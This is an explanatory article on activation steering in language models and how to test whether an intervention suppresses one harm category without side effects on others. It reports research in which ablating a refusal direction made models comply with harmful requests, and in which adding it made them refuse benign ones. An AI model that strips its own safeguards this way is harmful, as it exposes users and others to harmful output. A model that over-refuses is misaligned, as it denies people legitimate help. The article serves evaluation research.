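# Selectivity in behavioural steering: how to tell whether an intervention suppresses one category of harmful output and leaves the others unchanged

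## Steering, harm categories and why selectivity matters

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs. The model's weights stay the same, so it does not need retraining and an operator can switch the steering off. Researchers have used steering to make models more or less sycophantic, truthful or willing to refuse. Some propose selective steering as a safety measure, where a selective intervention suppresses one kind of harmful output, such as hate speech, and leaves everything else the model does unchanged.

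Most of the published evidence comes from open-weight models with up to about 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Anyone can download these models and edit their internals. Large commercial systems may behave differently, but outsiders usually cannot test this because they lack access to the internals.

### Activations and steering vectors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers, first with an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens, then with a small neural network that transforms the result. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. The list at a given layer is called the activation at that layer, and the running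 total that the layers add to is called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, the list has 1,600 numbers.

One can treat such a list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Steering relies on the hypothesis that concepts and behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space, so that moving the point along a behaviour's direction changes how much of that behaviour appears in the text.

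Researchers find a direction by comparing a model's activations on different examples. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) ran a model on two contrasting prompts, subtracted one activation from the other, and added the scaled difference to the activations of new prompts. A vector added during generation to change a behaviour is called a steering vector. Because a single pair gives a noisy result, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used unpaired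 examples. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is called the difference of means.

The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic as well as in whether the model refuses them, so subtracting one set from the other can mix topic with refusal. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by comparing harmful prompts the model refused with harmful prompts it answered.

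Applying the vector takes one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, h′ is the activation after steering, and α is the steering strength, which sets how far the activation moves along v. A negative α moves it in the opposite direction.

As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose two hateful texts have activations (8, 6) and (10, 6), with mean (9, 6), and two harmless texts have activations (5, 1) and (7, 3), with mean (6, 2). The vector from hateful to harmless is v = (6, 2) − (9, 6) = (−3, −4). If a new hateful prompt has activation h = (10, 5), the steered activation is h + αv. With α = 1 this is (7, 1), close to the harmless examples. With α = 2 it is (4, −3), well past them.

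Practitioners mostly find α by trial and error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes this as ad hoc tuning, in which too small a value fails to change the behaviour and too large a value degrades the model's performance. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their range of multipliers because both human readers and GPT-4 judged the text produced with larger ones to be worse.

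### Directional ablation

Directional ablation removes something from the activation instead of adding to it. Let r be a vector of length 1 that points along the direction in question. The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

In the example, v has length 5, so r = (−0.6, −0.8). For the hateful prompt, h·r = 10 × (−0.6) + 5 × (−0.8) = −10. Then (h·r)r = (6, 8), and h′ = (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3). Reversing the sign of r would give the same answer, and there is no α to choose.

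Now add a request for a bread recipe, with activation (8, −6). Its dot product with r is −4.8 + 4.8 = 0.

| Prompt | Before | Adding v (α = 1) | Adding v (α = 2) | Ablating r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful prompt | (10, 5) | (7, 1) | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |
| Bread recipe | (8, −6) | (5, −10) | (2, −14) | (8, −6) |

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, including the recipe's. Ablation shifts each activation in proportion to its existing component along r, so it leaves the recipe unchanged only because the example set that component to zero. A harmless prompt with a nonzero component along r will also be shifted. Neither formula has a term for the prompt's topic, so to make the intervention depend on topic, a designer has to add a gate, a rule that decides when to intervene.

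The table also shows a weakness of ablation. The harmless texts had a mean of (6, 2), which has a component of 5.2 along the hateful direction, but ablation sets that component to zero. The hateful prompt therefore lands beyond the harmless examples, in a region where the model may never have operated. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the general objection that the ablated point isn't guaranteed to be meaningful. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, ablation led to nonsense output.

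The two operations also differ in how widely researchers usually apply them. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at a single layer but ablated its direction at every layer, and they did both at every token position.

### Harm categories and the ways a harmful output can disappear

A harm category is one class of harmful output in a stated taxonomy, and taxonomies differ considerably. CatQA, a set of harmful questions, has 11 categories, while BeaverTails, a large collection of labelled prompts and answers, has 14. Google's *Safety settings* lists adjustable filters in the Gemini API for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, plus one for attempts to get round the safeguards. The "dangerous content" filter covers much that another taxonomy would split into weapons, drugs and self-harm. A claim to have suppressed one category is therefore hard to interpret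 unless it names the taxonomy used.

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and this leaves a strong trace in the activations. The refusal direction is the difference between the mean activations on requests the model refuses and on requests it answers. Arditi and colleagues approximated these two groups with harmful and harmless instructions, and studied the direction in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B refused to give three benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

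Steering can remove a harmful output by making the model refuse, but the model may also give a safe answer on the same topic. *SAFESTEER* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025), which steers with a separate vector for each harm category, includes an example of such an answer. Asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered model repeatedly proposed killing the opponent. The steered model advised fighting fair and not letting emotions interfere. Its advice rambles but stays on topic.

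The model may also produce incoherent text, which is harmless only because it has no meaningful content. Ghosh and colleagues describe gibberish as one extreme of their trade-off. In one of their configurations, unsafe answers on adult content fell from 87.5% to zero, while the coherence score dropped from 2.45 to 1.44.

These outcomes are easy to confuse when scoring answers. Arditi and colleagues used a refusal score, which searches the answer for stock refusal phrases, and a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. Together, the scores distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer, but not a good safe answer from nonsense, since neither contains a stock refusal phrase or anything harmful.

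The difference between a refusal and a safe, helpful answer matters a lot to users. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI stopped training its models to simply comply or refuse. Its earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request was worded like an engineering problem, but refused to give the same details when the request was slightly blunter. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Steering does not reliably produce this behaviour. SafeSteer is meant to produce safe content without refusing, but Kwon and colleagues found that it still gave short stock refusals to a substantial share of harmful prompts. They suggest that this is more likely when the underlying model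 already tends to refuse.

### Who wants control by category

Ghosh and colleagues motivate their method with a character in a crime game. Players will talk to the character about robberies, weapons and killings, so it is useless if it declines to discuss them. The studio still does not want it to produce other harmful content, such as hate speech or sexual content involving children. A general safety setting blocks the crime talk too, so the studio needs the model to stay in character and stop producing only the harms the studio wants to exclude.

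The demand comes from more than one research group. Google's documentation also uses video-game dialogue as its example of a case where a developer might allow more "dangerous" content. Developers can set a separate threshold for each category, but they can't turn off some protections, including those for child safety. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) includes a game company among its test scenarios, with rules written by professional red-teamers (people who attack systems to find their faults). The rules permit violent action but forbid showing severed limbs, although most taxonomies would class both as violence.

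Google meets the demand with filters, which inspect the text going in or coming out. If a filter blocks the text, the developer receives an error message instead of an answer. That breaks the game, which is a reason to prefer steering. But a filter leaves the model's computation alone, so although it may block the wrong text, it cannot degrade the text it lets through. A hate speech filter, for example, cannot alter how the model writes about burglary. A steering vector acts on activations that the model uses for every topic, so its effect on other categories has to be checked each time.

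Blanket refusal is the easiest result to produce and the opposite of what the studio wants. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering's side effects, left out the test of adding the refusal direction, partly because earlier work had shown that this makes models refuse all prompts indiscriminately. Aiming at one type of refusal may not help much. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different types of refusal have distinct directions but share a substantial common component. Ablating a single direction built from 11 sets of refused prompts suppressed refusal across categories. If steering works by making the model refuse hate speech, it may well strengthen that shared component and make the model refuse the crime dialogue too.

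### Why efficacy says nothing about selectivity

The target category is the one an intervention is meant to suppress, and an off-target category is any other, harmful or benign, that should stay as it was. Efficacy is how much the target changes. In an invented example, an intervention on the game character cuts hate speech from 40 answers in 100 to 4. Its efficacy is the same whether the character still gives usable lines about a heist 90 times in 100, as it did before, or only 10 times, because it now refuses nearly everything or has stopped forming sentences.

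Selective interventions and general damage to the model can both reduce harmful output in the target category. Higher efficacy does not distinguish them, because a model that outputs only nonsense has perfect efficacy against every category of harm. Only measurements of the off-target categories can show which has occurred.

Fine-tuning and prompting can also have unintended effects on other behaviours. Siu and colleagues collect earlier findings that fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by further training, can weaken its handling of toxicity even when the training data have nothing to do with safety, and that training on human feedback can induce sycophancy. Prompting needs the same check, because an instruction to avoid hate speech could also make a character evasive about crime. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including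 prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Efficacy and side effects generally rose together as steering grew stronger, and no activation method was more effective than the main prompting baseline without also having more side effects overall. The study induced concepts from a general list rather than suppressing harms, so the ranking may not carry over to safety, but it is still a good reason to include a plain prompt in any comparison.

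Several papers use "selective" to mean something other than selectivity between harm categories. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) select layers, steering only those where the average harmful and harmless activations point opposite ways along the chosen direction. They measure how often the steered model complies with harmful prompts and how well it keeps its fluency and general accuracy, but those scores do not separate harm categories. Kwon and colleagues select which prompts to steer, and other methods select individual components of the network. Such choices may reduce side effects, but an intervention confined to three layers can still suppress every harm category, and one applied throughout the network could in principle change only hate speech.

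## Defining selectivity so that a test can refute it

The claim that an intervention suppresses hate speech "and little else" is hard to refute because almost any result fits it. To make the claim testable, researchers need to specify which other categories should stay unchanged and how large a change in them would refute it.

A cross-effect matrix shows the evidence for a selectivity claim in one table. Each row is an intervention, each column is a category, and each cell gives the change the intervention caused in that category. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built one for each of three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered one behaviour at a time and had a judge model score every answer on 67 behaviours, such as initiative and empathy. They call the change in the steered behaviour the self-effect and every other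 change a cross-effect.

An intervention must change its target behaviour to count as selective, because a vector that does nothing also has no off-target effects. Ong and colleagues therefore kept a row only if steering reliably changed the behaviour it targeted, which left 47 to 52 of the 67 rows, depending on the model.

### Reading the matrix

The numbers in this matrix are invented. Each of the four interventions targets one harm category, and each cell shows the change in harmful answers per 100 prompts. The hate speech row continues the game character example.

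| Intervention aimed at | Hate speech | Harassment | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (harmful answers per 100)* | *40* | *30* | *35* | *30* |
| Hate speech | −36 | −12 | −1 | +1 |
| Harassment | −2 | −24 | +1 | −1 |
| Fraud | −1 | +2 | −28 | −2 |
| Weapons | −25 | −19 | −30 | −27 |

Suppose the developer set two conditions before running the test. The target category had to fall by at least 20 points, and no other category could move by more than 3 points in either direction. The 3-point limit is the equivalence margin, the largest off-target change that still counts as no change.

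All four interventions meet the condition on the target, but only the harassment and fraud interventions are selective, because they also keep every other cell in their rows within the margin. The hate speech intervention fails because harassment fell by 12 points. The weapons intervention is about as effective on its target as the fraud intervention, but it also suppresses every other category, as one would expect if it simply made the model refuse.

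A claim of selectivity needs a margin because a measured change is almost never exactly zero. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so two runs of the same unsteered model give slightly different counts. The developer has to fix the margin before the test, because otherwise it can be widened until the result fits. The margin should be small enough that users would not mind a change of that size, but large enough for the test to resolve. In Ong and colleagues' design, with 96 prompts and 20 answers per prompt for each intervention, the smallest detectable effect was typically 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale, so a margin of 0.05 would have been too small to test. They also set every statistically insignificant cell to zero. This is reasonable for mapping side effects, but a claim of selectivity can't rest on it, because a small and noisy test would then produce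 the most zeros. Showing that a change lies within a margin takes a different calculation from the usual test for a difference.

Every cell of the matrix has to be measured, because the effect of steering one behaviour on another is a poor guide to the effect in the other direction. In the example, steering against hate speech reduces harassment by 12 points, while steering against harassment barely affects hate speech. Real models show stronger asymmetries. Ong and colleagues found that in 18 to 26% of the behaviour pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough.

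Some behaviours change under almost any intervention, while others hardly change at all. The choice of measured behaviour explained 34 to 49% of the variation in effect size, whereas the choice of steered behaviour explained 5 to 15%. A developer who measures off-target effects only on behaviours that hardly change will pass the test easily.

### Which off-target categories count

Four kinds of column are worth separating, because an intervention can pass on one kind and fail on another.

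Categories close to the target are the most obvious risk. For hate speech, these would include harassment and perhaps insults in general. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which steering a model towards awareness of gender bias made its age bias worse.

Distant harms have no obvious link to the target, as with hate speech and fraud. The test should still include them, because distance in meaning does not reliably predict what a vector will do. Hiramatsu and colleagues also mention a "happiness" vector that made a model comply with harmful requests.

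An intervention can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses benign requests that resemble harmful ones. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In the game, the equivalent is a thief who will no longer talk about locks. A matrix made only of harm categories would not reveal over-refusal, because a refusal produces no harmful output.

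The last kind is general abilities, such as fluency, factual knowledge and arithmetic. These are the easiest to test, since standard benchmarks already exist, and they have received most of the attention. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé list, eight included some check of coherence or benchmark performance. Only one fully checked the behaviours closest to its target, and another did so in part.

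Goyal and Daumé propose three dimensions of specificity, by which they mean the absence of side effects, with efficacy measured separately:

- General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and performance on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity means that steering preserves the properties closely related to the target, which they call control properties.
- Robust specificity means that steering preserves those same control properties when the prompts change, for instance under attack.

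They apply these definitions to two problems. The first is over-refusal, where the target property is compliance with benign requests that the model wrongly refuses, and the control property is refusal of harmful requests. The robustness test adds a jailbreak, a text written to get round a model's safeguards, before the harmful requests. The second problem is a model that ignores a document it has been given and answers from memory. The target property is following the document when it contradicts what the model learned in training, and the control property is answering correctly from memory when there is no document. The robustness test adds a document with distracting, irrelevant information.

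Control specificity concerns the matrix columns nearest the target, and robust specificity requires measuring those columns again with different prompts. Testing whether the intervention still works on new prompts measures efficacy instead. Repeating the measurement matters because a property can hold on ordinary prompts and fail under attack, as Goyal and Daumé found for over-refusal.

Distant harms do not fit naturally into their scheme. Fraud, for example, is neither an unrelated ability nor a property closely related to hate speech, so anyone making a claim about harm categories has to add columns for such harms. Each column can also have its own margin. A three-point drop in accuracy on a general knowledge test may be tolerable, while three more answers in 100 with working instructions for a weapon are not.

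### What counts as a change

Suppose the hate speech intervention also halves the number of answers that help with fraud. Studies disagree about whether to count this as a side effect. Goyal and Daumé subtract the unsteered model's score from the steered model's score and count only a large negative difference as a failure. Siu and colleagues square the difference, so an improvement adds as much to their measure of side effects as a deterioration of the same size.

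The stricter rule fits a claim that an intervention does only one thing. If fraud also falls, the intervention has done something else, and whatever caused the drop may also be making the character evasive about robberies. A developer who only cares that nothing gets worse can make a weaker, one-sided claim, but should call it "no added harm" instead of selectivity. Some measures have no better or worse direction. For example, one of Siu and colleagues' tests records how often a model agrees with left-leaning opinions, and a shift either way is a side effect.

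Whoever makes the claim must also state whether it refers to absolute or relative change. If harmful answers in a category rise from 2 in 100 to 4 in 100, the increase is only 2 percentage points, which is within the example's margin, but the rate has doubled. A developer would surely want to know about the doubling if the category were sexual content involving children, while the absolute figure may be more useful for mild insults.

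Low baselines can also hide over-suppression. If an off-target category starts at 2 harmful answers in 100, it cannot fall by more than 2 points, so with a margin of 3 the intervention will appear selective on that category even if it suppresses every harmful answer. Siu and colleagues had the same problem when they considered steering models towards refusal, because their unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful prompts, which left almost no room for an effect. Off-target prompts therefore need to produce enough harmful answers before steering for a fall to be visible.

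Finally, a claim of selectivity must include the steering strength. Suppose the −36 and −12 in the hate speech row were measured at α = 2, and that at α = 1 hate speech falls by 22 points and harassment by 2. The vector is then selective at α = 1 but not at α = 2. A report should therefore give efficacy and side effects measured at the same strength.

Researchers choose the steering strength in different ways. For over-refusal, Goyal and Daumé tried five values from 0.5 to 4 and kept the one with the widest gap between compliance with harmless requests that look harmful and compliance with harmful ones. This rule takes the control property into account, so it selects a favourable strength. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that shifted the model's next-token probabilities too far on ordinary instructions, then chose the remaining one with the best result on the target.

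For each vector, Ong and colleagues found the widest range of strengths over which the text stayed coherent, measured every behaviour at five strengths within that range, and fitted a straight line. Each cell holds the slope of the line multiplied by the width of the range. This uses more evidence than a single strength would, but a straight line can miss a category that barely changes at low strengths and then changes sharply near the top of the range. Ong and colleagues tested for such curvature and found it in 12 to 23% of cases, against the 5% expected by chance, though they describe it as small. The usable ranges ran from ±0.008 to ±0.06 for vectors in Gemma-3-4B and from ±0.3 to ±0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the model and the vector.

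### Summarising a row in one or two numbers

A full row is awkward to compare across dozens of methods, and benchmarks usually compress it. Siu and colleagues use two formulas. Let y be the unsteered model's score on a dataset, from 0 to 1, and y′ the steered model's score. Then

effectiveness = mean of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √( mean of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets )

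Effectiveness is the gain divided by the headroom, which is the distance between the unsteered score and a perfect one. A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 each cover half the headroom, so both count as 0.5. The rationale is that improvement is harder when the score is already high.

They deliberately do not divide the off-target changes by the headroom. If they did, a drift of 1 point on a dataset with a baseline of 99% would count as much as a drift of 100 points on one with a baseline of 0%, since each equals the whole headroom. The 1-point drift hardly matters in practice. Reporting the undivided changes lets readers judge their size directly.

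Entanglement is a root mean square, which gives large changes more weight than a plain average would, but one large change can still produce the same score as many small ones. If an intervention moves each of nine off-target categories by 5 points, the mean of the squares is 0.0025 and the entanglement is 0.05. If another moves one category by 15 points and leaves the other eight unchanged, the mean of the squares is 0.0225/9 = 0.0025, and the entanglement is again 0.05. With an equivalence margin of 10 points, the first intervention is within the margin in every category, while the second exceeds it by 5 points in one.

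It also depends on how many unaffected categories the test includes. Adding 27 more would halve the second intervention's entanglement to 0.025 without changing its effect on the model. For a claim of selectivity, the largest off-target change in the row is a better summary than the average, and reporting the whole row is better than either.

Siu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. A weak intervention can score well on this ratio. If effects on the target and elsewhere both grow roughly in proportion to the steering strength, reducing the strength leaves the ratio about the same even when the intervention becomes too weak to be useful. At very low strengths, the denominator is mostly noise, so the ratio can take almost any value.

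Effectiveness is divided by the available headroom but entanglement is not, which adds to the problem. Suppose steering raises a target score from 0.900 to 0.915 and produces an entanglement of 0.02. Effectiveness is 0.015 / 0.10 = 0.15, and the ratio is 7.5, which looks excellent even though the typical off-target change of 2 points is larger than the 1.5-point gain on the target. Something like this may explain one of the benchmark's own results. A method called LAT had a ratio above 7 for reducing bias on two of the three main models, although the benchmark paper describes its absolute effectiveness as low. The paper says the weak bias results probably reflect baselines that were already high.

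In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem with a different kind of steering, in which they asked models in plain words to rewrite texts, for example to make a text harder to read and slightly longer. They represented each text as a point whose coordinates are its attribute scores, each scaled from 0 to 1, and split the error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. Orthogonality is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved.

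Suppose a text starts at 0.2 for reading difficulty and 0.2 for length, and the user wants difficulty 0.6 with the length unchanged. The model returns a text at 0.5 for difficulty and 0.6 for length. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Length rose by 0.4, and the total movement is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Large side effects are common in practice. The median orthogonality for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.718, and the prompting strategies that did little to help included telling models not to change anything else.

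Reporting miscalibration and orthogonality separately avoids the problem with the ratio. An intervention that barely moves anything may have low orthogonality, but its miscalibration will be close to 1, so its weakness stays visible. Unlike effectiveness, miscalibration also penalises overshooting. Orthogonality measures side effects as a share of the total movement, whereas entanglement measures their absolute size. Applying these measures to harm categories requires a stated goal for the target, such as zero hateful answers, and a common scale on which a point of fraud is comparable to a point of harassment. Like entanglement, orthogonality does not show which category moved.

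### Double dissociation

Even a row that stays within every margin may not show that an intervention is selective. In the matrix, the fraud intervention cut fraud by 28 points and left the other categories within their margins. It may have acted on something specific to fraud, or it may have made the model slightly more cautious about everything, with fraud the first category to drop. The weapons row fits the second explanation, because a larger dose of the same caution could cut fraud by 30 points and reduce the other categories too. This is a realistic concern because the columns in Ong and colleagues' matrices differed so much in sensitivity.

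The harassment row rules it out for these two categories. Steering against harassment reduced harassment and left fraud unchanged, while steering against fraud did the reverse. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and researchers who study brain damage have long relied on it. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

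Suppose each intervention only sets a general level of caution, and that more caution never increases the harmful answers in any category. Fraud fell further under the fraud intervention than under the harassment intervention, so the fraud intervention must have produced more caution. Harassment should then have fallen at least as far under the fraud intervention as it did under the harassment intervention, but it did not fall at all. A single level of caution therefore cannot explain both rows. In *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, Schmidt and Biafora (2023) prove the general result for visual awareness, that no theory with a single process of this kind can explain a double dissociation between two measures.

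The proof only needs one category to fall further under the first intervention and the other to fall further under the second, so no cell has to be zero. The hate speech row (falls of 36 and 12 points) and the harassment row (2 and 24) meet this condition, assuming the differences are larger than the noise. The two categories are therefore at least partly separable, even though the hate speech intervention failed the test of selectivity. Double dissociation is evidence about a pair of categories, so it can't replace checking each row against its margin.

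A double dissociation also requires less sensitive measurements than a single one. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares measures to barometers. If one reading changes and a second does not, we can safely conclude that the second quantity stayed the same only if its barometer responds to every change in pressure, however small, because a stuck needle would give the same reading. For a double dissociation, the needle may sometimes stick, as long as it does not systematically move the wrong way. Likewise, if a judge that labels harmful answers misses most fraud, almost any intervention will seem to leave fraud unchanged. With an equivalence margin, the judge has to detect only changes larger than the margin.

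There is more dispute about what a double dissociation proves about a system's internal structure. Neuropsychologists have often taken it as a sign of separate modules, but *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks that have no separable components in a strong sense. In an example from psychology, *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* used a memory model with no dedicated verbal or visual module and still reproduced a double dissociation between verbal and visual tasks.

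A language model is a distributed network too, so the harassment and fraud rows do not prove that it has separate mechanisms for harassment and fraud. They do show that these two interventions, at these strengths and on these prompts, can change either category without changing the other. That may be enough for the game studio if players write prompts like those in the test.

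## Choosing the categories, prompts and judges

A test can detect an off-target change only if some of its prompts elicit the change and the judge records it correctly. The judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, labels each output as harmful or not and assigns harmful outputs to a category. A poor choice of prompts or judge can make an intervention look more or less selective than it is.

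### Harm taxonomies

Researchers usually take their categories from an existing dataset. CatQA, for example, has 11 categories with 50 questions each. It puts hate, harassment and violence in one category, so a test built on it can't show whether an intervention on hate speech also changed harassment outputs.

For *BeaverTails*, a much larger dataset, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected answers to 16,851 prompts and had crowdworkers check them against 14 categories. Several people labelled each question-answer pair, giving 333,963 annotations for 99,734 distinct pairs. Each label applies to the question and answer together, so a harmful question with a harmless answer counts as safe. A pair can be labelled with several categories.

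*SALAD-Bench* (2024) sorts about 21,000 test items into 66 categories, grouped under 16 tasks and 6 domains. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) mapped ten earlier datasets onto one taxonomy of 44 categories and found them badly unbalanced, with over three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. A developer who pooled such prompts into one score for "all other harms" could easily miss a change in how the model responds to self-harm prompts. Xie and colleagues wrote new prompts until every category had ten.

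| Dataset | Categories | Size | What the category label describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 11 | 550 questions | The question |
| BeaverTails | 14 | 99,734 question–answer pairs | The pair, with several labels allowed |
| SALAD-Bench | 66 | About 21,000 items | The question |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 | 440 instructions | The instruction |

Ten prompts per category are enough to compare models across a wide range of topics, but not to check a 3-point margin in one category. With one answer per prompt, a single changed answer moves the category's score by 10 points. Sampling more answers per prompt helps, but the result still depends on the same ten prompts.

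Some researchers combine datasets. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* took its hate speech and crime prompts from SORRY-Bench, and its general safety prompts and shared pool of benign prompts from WildGuardMix. BeaverTails-V, a newer dataset related to BeaverTails, has 9 primary and 20 secondary categories according to *SGM* (2025), but it pairs text with images, so it doesn't replace the original for a text-only model.

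Starting with a fine-grained taxonomy is safer because a developer can merge two categories after the test, but splitting one means labelling everything again.

### When categories overlap

Finer categories don't remove overlap. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.408 between the labels for hate speech and discrimination, where 0 means the labels are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. *SALAD-Bench* describes toxic content, unfair representation and adult content as "distinct yet interconnected".

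Overlap between categories makes a claim of selectivity ambiguous. In the earlier matrix, the hate speech intervention failed because harassing answers fell from 30 in 100 to 18. Suppose that 12 of the original 30 harassed someone by attacking their religion, which makes them hate speech as well. An intervention that removed exactly those 12 answers would have removed only hate speech, as intended, but would still have failed the test.

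Some answers are both hateful and harassing, and the developer has to decide before the test how to count them. They could be counted only as hate speech, or the results could have separate columns for answers that are only hateful, only harassing, or both. With three columns, the developer could claim that the only-hateful and combined counts fall while the only-harassing count stays within its margin.

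Siu and colleagues' benchmark measures refusal on prompts from SALAD-Bench and bias on other datasets. To remove the overlap between the two, they dropped every refusal prompt tagged "Hate Speech" or "Stereotyping". Otherwise, an intervention on bias could have shifted the refusal score because both scores covered the same kind of content. But the refusal score no longer measures how the model handles requests for hate speech, so a developer who wants to suppress hate speech would need to put those prompts back and score them separately.

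### Categories the model almost never produces

If the unsteered model almost never produces a category of harmful output, steering has almost no room to reduce it. This floor effect, which also applies to Siu and colleagues' baselines of under 5%, is common in chat models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026), three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters complied with between 0 and 4 of 100 harmful prompts before steering.

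Baseline rates of harmful output also differ between categories. Among the more than 50 models that Xie and colleagues tested, all but a handful refused most requests related to harassment, while most gave legal advice. The average baseline can therefore seem high enough even when one category has almost no harmful output to suppress. Other set-ups leave plenty of room for a reduction. In *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) reported that two Llama models gave unsafe answers to between 70% and 92.5% of questions in three CatQA categories before steering.

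The easiest remedy is to choose prompts that the unsteered model already answers harmfully. *There Is More to Refusal* did this for part of its test set, which included 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered and 50 that it had refused. However, a model that samples its words at random may have answered some of the chosen prompts by chance. It will refuse some of these the second time, and the drop in harmful answers will look like an effect of steering. The developer should run the unsteered model again on the chosen prompts and use the second run as the baseline.

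Graded scores can pick up changes that a count of harmful answers misses. Ong and colleagues had their judge model score each behaviour from 1 to 4, and averaged the scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned it. If the judge assigns 70% to a score of 1, 20% to 2 and 10% to 3, the result is 1.4. But a model that refuses everything still scores close to 1 on every harm, and a change of 0.1 is harder to interpret than ten fewer harmful answers.

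Output probabilities go further, because they can change while the text stays the same. Cheng and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens most likely to open a refusal, such as "I". If the sum is P, their refusal metric is

log(P / (1 − P))

If steering raises P from 0.99 to 0.999, the metric rises from 4.6 to 6.9, although the model would refuse nearly every time in either case. However, the metric considers only the first token. "I" can also open a helpful answer, and the metric doesn't measure how harmful the rest of the answer is. It also requires access to the model's probabilities.

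The last remedy is to test a model with less safety training. In the first release of BeaverTails, the answers came from Alpaca-7B, a weakly aligned model, and annotators labelled 57% of the question-answer pairs unsafe. A rate that high can fall a long way, but the developer has to build a new vector for the substitute model, and the vector's side effects may differ. Siu and colleagues found that steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. A result from a substitute model is therefore weak evidence about the model that users will talk to.

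### Benign requests

The test also needs requests that the model should not refuse. Some should be benign lookalikes, which resemble harmful requests in wording or topic. For example, a teacher's question about how wartime propaganda dehumanised its victims may resemble a request for hate speech. XSTest and OR-Bench are collections of such prompts, and Ong and colleagues adapted some from XSTest.

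Every harm category in the matrix should have its own lookalikes, because side effects can differ between categories. An intervention on hate speech might make the model refuse the teacher, or it might make the game character refuse to discuss locks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a harmless question on the same topic as each harmful CatQA question they used. They needed these harmless questions to build their vectors, but a developer could write lookalikes for a test the same way.

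Ordinary requests, such as the one for a bread recipe, reveal broader damage. Cheng and colleagues' unsteered models answered at least 99% of ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Adding the refusal direction reduced this to at most 3%. Lookalikes would have exposed the refusals too, but a developer using only lookalikes couldn't have told whether the model refused only certain topics or nearly everything.

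### Keeping the vector's prompts out of the test

The prompts used to build a steering vector should not appear in the test. The vector is an average over particular examples, so it picks up some of their accidental features, such as a repeated phrase, and will probably work better on those examples than on new ones. Testing on them makes the intervention look more selective as well as more effective, because the off-target prompts played no part in building the vector and don't get the same advantage.

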